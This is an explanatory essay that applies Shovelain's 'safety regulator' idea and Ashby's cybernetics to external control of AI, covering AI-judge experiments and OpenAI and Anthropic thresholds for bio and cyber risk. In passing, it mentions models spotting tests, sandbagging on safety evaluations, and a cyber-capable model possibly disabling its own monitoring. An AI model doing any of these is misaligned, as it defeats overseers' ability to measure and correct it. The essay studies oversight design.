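# Safety regulators for AI systems: which capabilities need external control and how to build it

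## What a safety regulator is

A safety regulator is anything that controls a technology to make it less harmful. For example, a household fuse melts when too much current flows through the circuit, cutting the supply before the wiring can start a fire. A government agency can be a safety regulator, but so can a law, a software filter or a monitoring system.

The term in this sense comes from Justin Shovelain's *Safety regulators* (2020), a short post on the online forums LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Shovelain defines a safety regulator as a capacity that helps to control other capacities and so to "mitigate their downside effects". He uses "capacity" to mean a technology, resource or plan that changes the world, either by itself or by letting someone change it. This broad definition of a capacity covers an engine, a vaccination campaign, an AI system's skill at finding flaws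 in software, and the filter that keeps criminals from using that skill.

Shovelain was interested in the stretch between the day people first get hold of a technology and the day they can use it safely. He divides it into stages, with electricity as the example. At first people have no control at all, and nobody can generate a current. Then they have noisy control: someone can produce a spark now and then without knowing what to do with it. In the third stage people can channel electricity into their homes, where it occasionally kills someone or burns a house down. In the fourth, insulation and fuses make those accidents rare. Most technologies are worth having well before the fourth stage. Shovelain's worry is about exceptions, technologies so powerful that the harm from the second and third stages could outweigh everything people gain in those stages and the fourth put together. (A commenter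 on the LessWrong copy of *Safety regulators* pointed out that people usually learn what the fourth stage requires from the injuries of the third, and doubted that this would work for rare and very severe harms.)

### Which capacity to use next

To say when a technology is ready, Shovelain sorts capacities by how near they are to safe use:

- Potential capacities are all those that could exist, from the ones already in use to the ones that exist only in theory because something they depend on is still missing.
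- An available capacity is one that people could put to use immediately.
- An unlocked capacity is available and is also safe and beneficial to use, given the other technology around it.
- An implemented capacity is one that people have put to use.

A house with a live cable at the gate and no fuse box has electricity available but not unlocked. When an electrician fits the fuses, the current stays exactly as it was and only its surroundings change. So whether a capacity is unlocked depends on the controls around it at least as much as on the capacity. (Shovelain also uses "unlock" more loosely, as when he writes that engines unlocked railways. The engine there supplies a missing part and makes nothing safer.)

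His rule for what to do next is to use a capacity if it is unlocked. If it is not, the rule is either to build a safety regulator for it first, provided that the regulator is itself unlocked, or to choose a different capacity.

His worked example is nuclear energy. Access to radioactive material put control of chain reactions, in which each splitting atom sets off others, within people's reach. Physicists used experiments and calculations to learn how to control these reactions. That knowledge unlocked the controlled use of chain reactions, and people then used them.

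This fits reactors much better than bombs. Nuclear weapons had existed for well over a decade when permissive action links, coded locks that guard against unauthorised use, came in during the 1960s. According to Anders Sandberg in *Differential Technology Development*, the armed forces resented the locks, adopted them slowly, and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. The methods that keep a reactor steady did nothing to prevent unauthorised use of weapons. Shovelain allows for this when he writes that regulators are somewhat specialised for the capacities they unlock, but anyone applying the rule has to name a capacity narrower than "nuclear energy" or "AI".

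AI companies have already done something like what the rule requires. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with guidance from more than 100 experts, describes releases in 2025 for which the companies' own tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices developing biological weapons. Several companies added safeguards and released the systems. Whether this unlocked anything depends entirely on how good the safeguards were, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reports that users can consistently get around the safeguards on systems with advanced biological and chemical abilities. If that is right, the companies followed the form of the rule without unlocking the capacity.

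### What the rule leaves out

Shovelain calls his rule a greedy heuristic, a term from computer science. Ideally, people would choose the best order in which to introduce technologies, but nobody can compare all the possible orders. A greedy algorithm avoids the comparison by taking whatever looks best at the next step. Suppose a cashier has coins worth four, three and one and must pay out six using as few coins as possible. The greedy method takes the four first, so the customer gets three coins (four, one, one) when two threes would have done. Shovelain asks only that each new capacity leave the world better off than it was just before. That is much easier to check than a whole plan, but it can miss the best plan in the same way.

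He acknowledges that the rule excludes any step that makes things worse for a while, even if it eventually makes them better. A city following it strictly would never dig up its streets to lay sewers. He also concedes that using a locked capacity may do net good if a regulator is in place before the harm occurs. That exception is reasonable but easy to abuse, since anyone in a hurry can promise that the regulator will be ready in time.

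An unlocked capacity may not stay unlocked. Encryption is an example, though not one Shovelain uses. Banks and hospitals can rely on today's encryption because no existing machine can practically break it. Sandberg expects fully developed quantum computers to break nearly all of it, which would make a capacity that had been safe for decades unsafe even though the capacity itself had not changed. Cryptographers are trying to put replacements in place before then. Shovelain mentions a related case, in which a capacity does good only for a time and becomes harmful unless other capacities follow it soon enough.

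A regulator may also need a regulator of its own. Casper and Mindermann report that leading AI developers increasingly use AI systems to oversee other AI systems. Their staff may then struggle to understand and verify the overseer. Under Shovelain's rule, such an overseer is a locked capacity until someone can check it, and until then it cannot unlock anything else.

The rule doesn't rank capacities that are unlocked at the same time. Shovelain assumes that people have some other way of choosing among them, and suggests TWEAK, an early AI program that orders the steps in a plan, as a starting point.

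One weakness is missing from his list. He writes throughout about what "we" should implement, as if a single chooser were in charge. With many independent choosers the rule gets much harder to keep. Sandberg describes the problem as the unilateralist's curse: if one actor is enough to release a technology, and each may misjudge it, then the chance that somebody releases it by mistake approaches certainty as the number of actors grows. If each of *n* actors errs independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one error is

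1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

and with twenty actors who are each right 95% of the time, that comes to about 64%. The same arithmetic is good news for people who build regulators, as Sandberg notes. A useful safety technology does not need everyone's agreement either, and a single willing funder may be enough.

Shovelain ends his post by asking for more detail on how one capacity can prevent the negative effects of another, but he gives no general answer. The answer is short for a fuse, but for AI it includes tests of what a system can do, filters on what it will answer, monitors on what it does, and deliberate delay. How well any of these works is mostly an empirical question.

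### Differential technological development

Shovelain offered the idea as an addition to differential technological development, which Nick Bostrom proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom used the term to mean slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. Michael Nielsen (2024) traces the term to that paper, while Sandberg credits Bostrom's later book, *Superintelligence* (2014).

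Bostrom, a philosopher, argued that the world probably cannot stop the development of a technology with large commercial potential, at least if it needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban is enough for some technologies. Governments could tolerate a few violations of a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, but not even one violation of a ban on self-replicating machines able to destroy the biosphere. Even where they cannot stop a technology, governments and funders can influence how fast technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biology, that would mean promoting vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors while delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

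Sandberg's survey of past bans mostly supports doubts about whether bans work. Canada banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied for the ban. In the 1990s the United States tried to limit the spread of strong encryption, but it spread anyway as portable code. The 1995 protocol against blinding laser weapons has held up better. Sandberg finds that bans can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, when few people want it, or when one body both decides on the ban and enforces it. Even so, he finds that no ban has been completely effective. AI partly meets the first condition, since the largest systems need enormous data centres, but it falls far short of the second because so many people want it.

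Shovelain found that this literature did not address how technologies interact. Earlier writers had compared rates of progress or amounts of work remaining, or had advised putting safe technology before unsafe technology. That advice does not specify what a protective technology has to do to the dangerous one.

Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, came closer to that question two years later. In a summary that they posted online, they separate three kinds of technology that reduce risk:

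- Safety technologies modify the risky technology. Sandberg, who was one of the co-authors, gives the example of equipment that captures carbon from fossil-fuel power plants.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk and leave the risky technology as it is. Sandberg's example is the seat belt.
- Substitute technologies bring similar benefits at less risk, as clean energy does when it replaces fossil fuels.

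The boundary between the first two is soft, since an airbag, which Sandberg also counts as defensive, is surely a modification of the car. Both are still safety regulators in Shovelain's sense, because they keep the harm from something else small while people go on using it. A substitute controls nothing, so a country that builds wind farms instead of coal plants is following the other branch of Shovelain's rule and choosing a different capacity. For AI, substitution may be the less widely available option. A hospital may be able to replace a general-purpose system with a limited diagnostic tool, but a customer who wants a system that can do almost any office task has no obvious low-risk equivalent to buy.

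Sandbrink and colleagues weakened their claims as they revised *Differential technology development*. The October 2022 version presented differential technology development as a principle of responsible innovation. In the later abstract, they call it "one lens" for generating policy options and say it does not replace broader governance. The peer-reviewed version, Sandbrink (2024), was renamed *Risk-sensitive innovation*. Their caution seems right, because the approach works only if somebody can anticipate which technologies will be harmful and affect their timing, and they found that both are "sometimes viable".

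### Bridges, and control from outside

A reader of Shovelain's post asked where the regulator is in a bridge, since safety is part of what a bridge is for. People build bridges to get across a gap, and a better bridge gets more people across, meaning that fewer die on the way.

Shovelain's definition requires two capacities, one controlling the other. A rough test of whether a safety feature is a regulator is to imagine removing it. A bridge without railings or a weight limit still carries traffic, though more dangerously, so the railings and the limit are regulators. The strength of the deck is not a second capacity, because the bridge could not carry traffic without it. An engineer who strengthens the deck improves the bridge itself, and a bridge that is safe for this reason is safe by design.

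Bridges are also an easy case, because nobody who crosses one wants to fall. An AI system that helps an attacker break into a hospital's network is doing what its user wants. Improving a system's performance therefore does not make it safe, and someone has to work on safety separately.

Where safety regulators can supply external control depends on how AI systems are built. An AI model is a computer program that developers create largely by training it on data. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. A frontier model is one of the most capable models of its time. An agent is an AI model that takes many actions in a row, using tools such as a web browser or a command line, with little or no human oversight.

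A developer can try to make a model behave well, for instance by training it to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can also put external controls around the model, such as a separate filter that reads each answer before the user sees it, or permissions that keep an agent out of the payroll system. These controls do not rely on the model's good behaviour. Casper and Mindermann make a similar distinction between alignment, which is creating or modifying an AI so that it behaves as intended, and control, which is monitoring an existing system and intervening where necessary.

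Shovelain's term "safety regulator" includes more than external controls. A training method that makes a model refuse counts as one by his wording, because it is a capacity that helps control another capacity. It isn't external, though, because everything depends on what the model does once training is over.

Sandberg would put most of the effort into controlling what a capable AI system is motivated to do, which he considers far more feasible than confining an unruly one. A factory can fence off an industrial robot, but similar barriers rule out many of the most valuable uses of AI, such as driverless cars and open-ended question answering. He also quotes the security engineering maxim that security should be built in rather than bolted on, which the history of the nuclear locks supports.

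It is hard to check whether the safety built into a model works. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer who cannot fully trust the tests cannot be sure that the model is safe by design, and so has good reason to want a second control that would still work if the built-in safety failed.

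External control also has a weak point, because it depends on somebody staying in charge of where the model runs. Some developers publish the weights of their models, and anyone who downloads them can run the model without a filter and retrain it to stop refusing. Casper and Mindermann estimate that these open-weight models are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier, depending on the capability. By that estimate, a filter on a frontier developer's own service keeps a dangerous capability out of general reach for at most a year, unless open-weight developers find safeguards that still work after download or withhold some of their models.

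## What a regulator needs in order to work

Researchers have studied regulators since the 1940s in cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organisations. In this field, a regulator is anything that keeps a quantity within acceptable limits despite disturbances, as a thermostat does with room temperature. A safety regulator keeps harm within acceptable limits, so the general findings about regulators apply to it.

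### The control loop

A regulator works in a loop. It senses something about its surroundings, decides what to do, intervenes, and then senses what has changed, including the effects of its own intervention. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) uses this loop to classify the ways people lose control of things. In a fuse, one strip of metal does the sensing, deciding and intervening, because the current it has to detect also melts it. Most regulators divide these jobs among several parts or people, any one of which can fail while the others work.

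Sensors can fail outright, as when ice crystals blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 and the crew lost control of the aircraft. Readings can also be too coarse, too old or unrepresentative. A bus company that plans its routes from its timetable app's data may cut routes that elderly people rely on, because many of them don't use the app.

A regulator with good readings can still fail if it handles them badly. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, detected Elaine Herzberg 5.6 seconds before it hit and killed her, but its software did not correctly classify her as a pedestrian or predict her path. People can also fail to respond to what they notice. A paramedic who finds several critical patients at once may freeze, and a driver may see ice on the road but keep to the speed he had already chosen.

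An intervention can fail because its mechanism is faulty, but also because the right action comes too late or in the wrong place. A doctor may give antibiotics after an infection has already spread. France's Maginot Line was well built, but the German army went round it through Belgium.

Some control loops fail without any part breaking. Chin and colleagues describe a person overseeing an assembly process too complex for them to follow. The overseer receives plenty of information but cannot decide what to do about it, and so does nothing. The failure was predictable because the process can go wrong in more ways than the overseer can respond to.

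### Enough responses

W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, made this last condition precise in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He treats regulation as a game between a disturbance and a regulator, played on a table of outcomes. The disturbance picks a row. The regulator, knowing the row, picks a column, and the cell where they meet is the outcome. The regulator aims for as few different outcomes as possible across all possible rows.

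Ashby assumes that no outcome appears twice in the same column, which means that if the regulator always made the same response, every disturbance would lead to a different outcome. In a table with *r* rows and *c* columns, the regulator then can't reduce the number of distinct outcomes below *r*/*c*. Each outcome appears at most once per column, so it can cover at most *c* rows, and covering all *r* rows takes at least *r*/*c* outcomes.

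With 16 possible disturbances and 4 responses, the regulator can therefore do no better than 16/4 = 4 distinct outcomes. To get down to one outcome it would need 16 responses. Ashby calls the number of distinct possibilities "variety" and usually measures it as a logarithm, which turns the division into a subtraction:

*V*(outcomes) ≥ *V*(disturbances) − *V*(responses)

Variety can be measured in bits by taking the base-2 logarithm of the number of possibilities. In the example, the minimum is 4 − 2 = 2 bits, or four outcomes. This limit is the law of requisite variety. Ashby also proves a version that uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty that accounts for how likely each possibility is. If the 16 disturbances are equally likely, and the regulator uses its 4 responses equally often and always meets the same disturbance with the same response, the minimum is again 2 bits. Any randomness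 in the choice of response raises that minimum.

The law follows from the mathematics of tables rather than from experiment, so no new invention can overturn it. Whether it applies to a particular regulator depends on whether the assumption about columns holds. Ashby shows that if each outcome can appear *k* times in a column, the minimum falls by log *k*. With *k* = 4 in the example, it falls to 4 − 2 − 2 = 0 bits, so four responses may be enough to produce the same outcome every time. *The Law of Requisite Variety*, a short reference page, calls this effect buffering. A tortoise's shell works this way because blows and bites of every kind have much the same effect on the animal inside, whereas a fencer, who has no such protection, needs a parry for every thrust.

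A fuse has only two states, intact and melted, but it can deal with every possible overload because melting cuts the circuit whatever the cause. Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026), in *The CASE Framework*, conclude from Ashby's law that unaided human oversight of AI agents fails structurally, because agents can behave in far more ways than a person can respond to. That follows if the overseers want to correct each action and let the agent carry on, but not if they are content to switch the agent off, because shutdown, like a melting fuse, is a single response to any number of faults.

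Switching an agent off also stops its useful work, so people hesitate to do it. Chin and colleagues distinguish between intrinsic variety (what a system can do) and effective variety (what it will do). Only effective variety counts. A heating system that could cope with a blizzard may still fail in one if nobody has configured it to run at full power. Likewise, an off switch that nobody is willing to press does not add to a regulator's effective variety.

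### What the good regulator theorem proves

A regulator with enough responses still has to pick the right one. Conant and Ashby (1970) present a much-quoted theorem about what this requires in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. They call a regulator optimal if it makes the outcomes as predictable as possible, meaning that it minimizes their entropy. They prove that the simplest optimal regulator has one definite response to each state of the system, given by a mapping *h*: *S* → *R* from states to responses.

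To prove this, suppose that an optimal regulator sometimes makes one response and sometimes another in the same state, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting some probability towards the likelier outcome would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator wasn't optimal. Therefore, all the responses an optimal regulator uses in a given state must lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them.

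"Model" in this theorem means only that the system's state determines the regulator's actions. A fuse meets that standard, since the current determines whether it melts. Several states can share a response, and if a single response suits every state, the "model" contains no information about the system.

People often cite the theorem for a much stronger claim, that any working regulator must contain a kind of simulation of what it regulates. Telukunta and colleagues, for instance, write that every good regulator "must contain a model" of its system. Conant and Ashby invited this reading with their title, and with an abstract that says the regulator must be isomorphic to the system, matching it part for part. But the theorem does not cover regulators that are merely good enough. Conant and Ashby also acknowledge that a regulator can be optimal without being a model, if it is more complicated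 than it needs to be. And their definition of optimal concerns how predictable the outcome is, not whether it is good, so a regulator that kept a living room at exactly 50°C would be optimal.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (Ruffini, 2025) reports the criticism that the 1970 proof does not clearly establish its main claim, and points to a stricter result from control engineering, the internal model principle. Under this principle, a controller that perfectly cancels a given class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. The classical proof of this principle holds only for linear systems, in which effects are proportional to causes and add up. Nonlinear systems need extra conditions, which a society full of AI systems is unlikely to meet.

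What is left is modest but still useful. To get the best result, a regulator has to tell apart the situations that call for different responses, and it can ignore every other difference. (Whether anyone can learn which differences matter before a capability exists is a separate question.)

### Seeing the cause or only the error

A cow's brain contains a centre that makes the body produce more heat when the blood cools. Conant and Ashby call this error control, because the response starts only after the blood has cooled. The cow also has cause control. If ice-cold air blows past her, nerves in her skin detect the cold, and her blood temperature rises without falling first.

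A regulator that senses only errors can never be perfect, since it needs an error to act on. The better it regulates, the less information it gets about the disturbances it has to counter. Ashby imagines a buyer comparing the temperature records of two water baths after a day of similar disturbances. The better bath is the one whose record shows no trace of the heat and cold that reached it, but an error-controlled regulator has only that record to work from.

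Conant and Ashby describe error control as primitive and inferior. That seems too harsh for a new technology, because a regulator can watch for a cause only if somebody has thought of it, whereas an error may show up whatever its cause. The cow in their example regulates its temperature with both kinds of control, keeping error control as the reserve. Error control should still not be used alone, because some errors are too harmful to allow even once.

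### An experiment with AI judges

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, October 2026) tested part of this theory on AI judges, which are AI models that check the output of other models. A judge that receives only the finished answer is an error-controlled regulator. It can detect that an answer reads oddly, but not that the answer contradicts a document the judge never received.

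In one case, the question was how much homeowners typically pay to build an extra storey. The AI system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain the answer. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the same judge was also given the passages, it flagged the error, because one passage gave a price range per square foot.

Kumar and colleagues used seven public datasets and kept the judge, prompt and scoring the same, changing only whether the judge received the material that the answer had to respect, such as a source article or the user's instructions. On 1,100 factual claims, they measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims that a judge catches and the share of good claims that it does not flag. Guessing scores 0.5. Three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source document and between 0.775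 and 0.795 with it. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but paying more did not make up for the missing document.

They then closed the loop, by returning the judge's complaints to the model that had written the answers and having it revise them. The results after one round were as follows:

| | Constraints in instructions met | Questions answered correctly | Arithmetic problems solved |
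|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| Feedback from a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| Feedback from a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| An instruction to revise, with no feedback | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| Feedback from an automatic checker that knows the errors | 90% | 81% | 91% |

The uninformed judge's feedback lowered the share of constraints met from 84% to 70%. The model fixed 90 constraints and broke 331 after receiving this feedback, whereas it fixed 98 and broke 56 when simply told to revise. In a smaller run, the damage built up over three rounds, with the share falling from 85% to 73%, then 71%, then 68%.

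The uninformed judge in this test received none of the user's instructions, which is harsher than most real uses. When Kumar and colleagues gave it the user's request and withheld only the detailed constraints, the share of constraints met still fell by 8 percentage points. The question-answering test is more realistic, since the judge had the question and lacked only the source. The answers got slightly worse, but the decline was no clearer than after a bare instruction to revise. On arithmetic, the bare instruction did the most damage, which suggests that an unnecessary intervention can be worse than a badly informed one.

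Access to the material did not guarantee a good result either. On the instructions test, the informed judge did not clearly do better than a bare request to revise, and on arithmetic it left the answers slightly worse. A different informed judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, improved the results on all three tests. Across the loops, the outcome seemed to depend on how many of a judge's complaints were correct.

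More material did not always help. On news summaries, giving the judge a correct human-written summary along with the article removed 82% of the precision that the article had added, apparently because the judge marked faithful sentences as errors if the human summary had left them out. In another test, a judge given about a tenth of the source found almost as many errors as with the whole source, but raised somewhat more false alarms.

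Before running the experiments, Kumar and colleagues wrote down 83 testable predictions, many of them derived from Ashby's theory. Of the 81 they tested, 50 went in the predicted direction and only 32 met the numerical threshold set for them. Most of the theory's quantitative predictions failed, including every attempt to use information theory to predict results for individual items, but the broad prediction that a judge needs access to the material held up well. Ashby's theory is therefore useful for working out what to ask about a regulator, though so far it is a poor way to calculate how well one will work.

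### Enough speed

In Ashby's game the regulator finishes its move before the outcome begins to form, but real regulators often cannot act that early. A mouse that notices a cat approaching and has a hole to run to can still be caught if it is too slow.

A regulator is limited partly by how fast information can reach it. In an exercise by Ashby, a general faces ten enemy divisions, each able to vary its movements by a million bits a day. The general has ten signallers, who can each transmit 60 letters a minute for eight hours a day, at 2 bits a letter. Together they can send 576,000 bits a day, less than 6% of the ten million the general would need for complete control. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Use of Agent Beings*, a paper on applying cybernetics to AI agents, conclude that engineers should make sure the communication link is adequate before they refine the decisions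 that depend on it.

The other part is how fast the thing under control can change. Nuclear reactors, Shovelain's example of a capacity that people learned to control, depend on a lucky fact about timing. When a uranium-235 nucleus splits, it releases two or three neutrons, some of which split other nuclei. The multiplication factor, *k*, is the number of splits in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. At *k* = 1 the power is steady. Suppose a small disturbance raises *k* to 1.001.

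More than 99% of the neutrons are prompt, meaning that they come out almost at the instant of splitting. As a round textbook figure for a water-cooled reactor, a prompt neutron takes about a ten-thousandth of a second to cause the next splitting. If all neutrons were prompt, there would be 10,000 generations in a second, and the power would grow in that second by a factor of

1.001¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 22,000

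Operators control a reactor by moving rods that absorb neutrons, and no rod could move fast enough to stop this.

However, about 0.65% of the neutrons are delayed. They come from fragments of the split nucleus that first have to decay, which takes about 13 seconds on average. These neutrons are rare, but they arrive so late that they dominate the average time between generations:

0.9935 × 0.0001 s + 0.0065 × 13 s ≈ 0.085 s

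That makes about 12 generations a second instead of 10,000. Since 1.001¹² ≈ 1.012, the power grows by about 1.2% a second and doubles in about a minute. A fuller calculation, which treats short and long delays separately, gives a quick initial jump of nearly a fifth and then a doubling about every 40 seconds. Control rods can drop into the core within a few seconds, so there is time to act in either case.

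This works only while *k* stays less than about 0.65% above 1. Beyond that, prompt neutrons alone can keep the reaction growing, and the rods are too slow again. Reactor designers therefore build fast rods and keep the reactor in the range where it changes slowly enough for them to work.

Delayed neutrons are a natural feature of uranium fission, and there is no reason to expect every dangerous technology to have an equivalent. People can sometimes add a delay, as a bank does when it holds a large transfer overnight.

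### Power and independence

A regulator needs the power to act, as well as good information and speed. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, engineers had correctly identified the risk that seals in its booster rockets would fail in the cold. NASA's managers were under pressure to keep to the schedule and launched anyway. Chin and colleagues count this as a failure of decision-making, which it was for NASA as a whole, but the engineers' problem was that they had no power to stop the launch. Similarly, a developer that has published a model's weights can discover a danger and have no way to withdraw the copies.

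A regulator's power also needs limits. Judging by the arithmetic test, a regulator that intervenes without good reason can do more damage than the errors it is meant to correct.

Finally, the controlled system should not be able to influence the regulator's verdict. Kumar and colleagues had a program score the revised instructions and arithmetic, because a second AI judge might have shared the first one's errors and counted them as improvements. They also argue that someone other than the judge has to define what counts as an error, since a judge could otherwise avoid being wrong by reporting almost nothing. Shared weaknesses are a particular concern when AI systems check each other. Telukunta and colleagues cite reviews of large deployments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together.

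It is hard for a regulator to be both independent and well informed. The people who know most about an AI system are usually the ones who built it. If an inspector relies on their records, the builders choose what to reveal, but without those records the inspector may know too little to judge the system.

A regulator for an AI capability therefore has to meet five requirements:

- Sight of the cause: it gets information about what leads to the harm, and can tell apart the situations that need different responses.
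- Enough responses: it has a usable response to each of those situations, or one blunt response whose cost people will accept.
- Enough speed: it can go once round the control loop before the harm is done, if necessary because someone has slowed the AI system down.
- Power to intervene: whoever or whatever detects the danger can stop it, or can reach someone who will.
- Independence from what it controls: the AI system and its developer cannot decide what the regulator detects or what counts as a failure, and a fault in the system does not disable the regulator too.

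## Which AI capabilities need an external regulator

Most of what AI systems can do needs no special regulator. If a model adds up expenses wrongly, the user notices, complains and perhaps moves to a competitor. If the mistake loses a client money, the client can sue. This kind of error control is good enough for expenses because the person harmed can see the fault and has a reason to act, and because the first fault is small enough to learn from.

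That arrangement does not work when the user wants to cause harm. A criminal will not complain about a model that helped him, and competition between developers gives him more such models to choose from. The arrangement also does not work when the harm falls on people who never used the system, or when the first failure is too damaging to be an acceptable way to learn.

### Tests for needing a regulator

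OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, set out criteria for picking out the dangerous cases in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). Under this framework, the company measures certain capabilities before it releases a major model and prepares safeguards for them. It tracks a capability this closely if the risk meets five criteria:

- Plausible: someone can identify a chain of causes that leads from the capability to severe harm.
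- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: the harm could amount to thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- Net new: without frontier AI, the tools of about 2021 would not let the same kind of person cause the same harm on the same scale or at the same cost.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or there is no feasible way to remedy it.

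Almost any capability can meet the plausibility criterion, since it takes only a little imagination to describe how one could lead to catastrophe. The criterion is useful mainly because someone has to write down the steps from capability to catastrophe, and whoever builds a regulator needs to know which step to block. It can't help with dangers that nobody has thought of.

Whether a risk counts as severe depends on the company's threshold, and OpenAI has set two. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its obligations under a Californian law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The *Frontier Governance Framework* counts a risk as severe if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack that killed 500 people would be above this threshold but below the one in the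 *Preparedness Framework*. Neither threshold clearly covers a rigged election.

The fixed date in the "net new" criterion matters because, if OpenAI compared each model with the best one already on the market, many small improvements could make a dangerous capability common without any single model adding much. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also uses a fixed baseline in one part of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), where it compares a model's help with that of the best models of 2023. The "net new" criterion otherwise excludes little. For example, a fraud that once needed a call centre and now needs one laptop is net new because its cost has changed.

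The last criterion is whether error control is good enough. When harm builds slowly and people can undo it, a law passed after the first few cases may be enough. Harm that builds slowly without anyone noticing is harder to handle. Leaded petrol, for example, poisoned people for decades before governments banned it. OpenAI's wording covers such a case only if no feasible remedy exists, and early on, a remedy usually seems feasible.

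Unlike the other criteria, measurability describes the state of testing, not the danger. A capability can be dangerous before anyone knows how to measure it. OpenAI partly allows for this with a second list, its Research Categories, for capabilities that might cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria. The company studies these capabilities and works on tests for them, but does not set thresholds for them. In 2025 it moved help with nuclear and radiological weapons to this list, partly because nobody can fully study how to build a nuclear weapon without classified information. The list also includes sandbagging, in which a model does worse on a safety test than it would in real use. Sandbagging is hard to measure, and it can make tests understate the model's other capabilities.

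It makes more sense to let measurability decide what kind of regulator a capability gets. If a capability meets the other criteria but nobody can measure it, a control triggered by a test result won't work. Either the control has to be on all the time, or the developer has to assume the model has the capability. Developers have moved some way towards this. OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. In 2024 Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which may miss emerging risks, and began to require a positive case that a model was far enough from each threshold.

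A sixth test, missing from OpenAI's list, is whether existing controls are enough. Someone who obtained a perfect design for a nuclear bomb from an AI model would still need fissile material and specialised equipment, which governments guard. A new regulator is worth creating only if existing controls are inadequate, for example because they are too slow to keep up with an AI system or cannot stop it.

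### Chemical and biological weapons

Help with biological weapons passes almost every test. The path to harm is clear, because a model could give someone with a little training the expertise they lack to make a known pathogen. OpenAI estimates that the worst new agents could kill millions. Nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release. Criminal law does little to deter an attacker who expects to die or does not expect to be caught. Chemical weapons are a weaker case because a nerve agent does not spread from person to person, and OpenAI prioritizes testing its models for biological risks because the potential harm is more severe.

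OpenAI and Anthropic each set two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, one for novices and one for experts. OpenAI's lower threshold, called High, applies to models that give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. Anthropic's lower threshold applies to models that can significantly help people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain weapons capable of catastrophic damage and use them. Anthropic's threshold therefore includes use of the weapon, whereas a model can reach OpenAI's by helping only with its creation.

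The upper thresholds differ more. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and several recent PhDs, but without any of the few hundred specialists in the world who could design a new weapon on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model crosses the threshold if it can take the specialist's place. OpenAI's upper threshold, called Critical, covers a model that enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can carry out all the engineering or synthesis of a biological threat, even an already regulated one, without human intervention. A model that could produce a known pathogen in a fully automated laboratory would thus be Critical for OpenAI but might not cross Anthropic's upper threshold.

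The companies also promise different responses. OpenAI promises to stop developing a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic plans to extend its current protections, such as filters and restricted access, to more kinds of request, and to send policymakers recommendations for detecting such threats early. It thinks the whole industry should go further, so that even well-funded attackers could not reliably get past the safeguards or steal the model, but it does not commit to meeting that standard alone.

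### Cyberattack

OpenAI classes a model as High in cybersecurity if it removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from scaling up. It might do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the finding and exploiting of flaws that matter in practice.

A model with suitable tools reaches the Critical threshold if it can, without human intervention, find zero-days of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and turn them into working attacks. Zero-days are flaws unknown to the software's makers, so no fix exists. A model also reaches the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

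OpenAI has already applied this definition in *Path to Astra* (2026), where it designated its model Astra as the first to reach Critical. Astra had built a chain of attacks that took control of a computer when its browser opened a single file. It had also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control. On a benchmark of 20 recent flaws in a browser component, it found and used two further flaws that nobody had reported.

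Whether a cyberattack meets the severity criterion depends on its target. A company that loses its files can often restore them from a backup, while an attack on a hospital or a chemical plant can kill people. The stronger argument for a new regulator is that attacks may outpace the existing control, in which someone finds a flaw, the maker writes a fix and users install it. This has worked tolerably while finding flaws was slow, skilled work. If attackers can automate that work, installing fixes becomes the slow step, and hospitals and water companies are slow to install them. Defenders can use the same models, so the regulator has reason to distinguish between users rather than simply block the capability.

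Cyber capability also threatens the other regulators. OpenAI warns that a model that can work alone for long periods and break through technical barriers could disable the monitoring that its other safeguards depend on. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique of the 2025 text, points out that cyber is the only category in which reaching a threshold triggers safeguards against the model itself rather than its users. The critique expresses moderate worry about the thresholds, especially this one, because setting it too high would also delay those safeguards.

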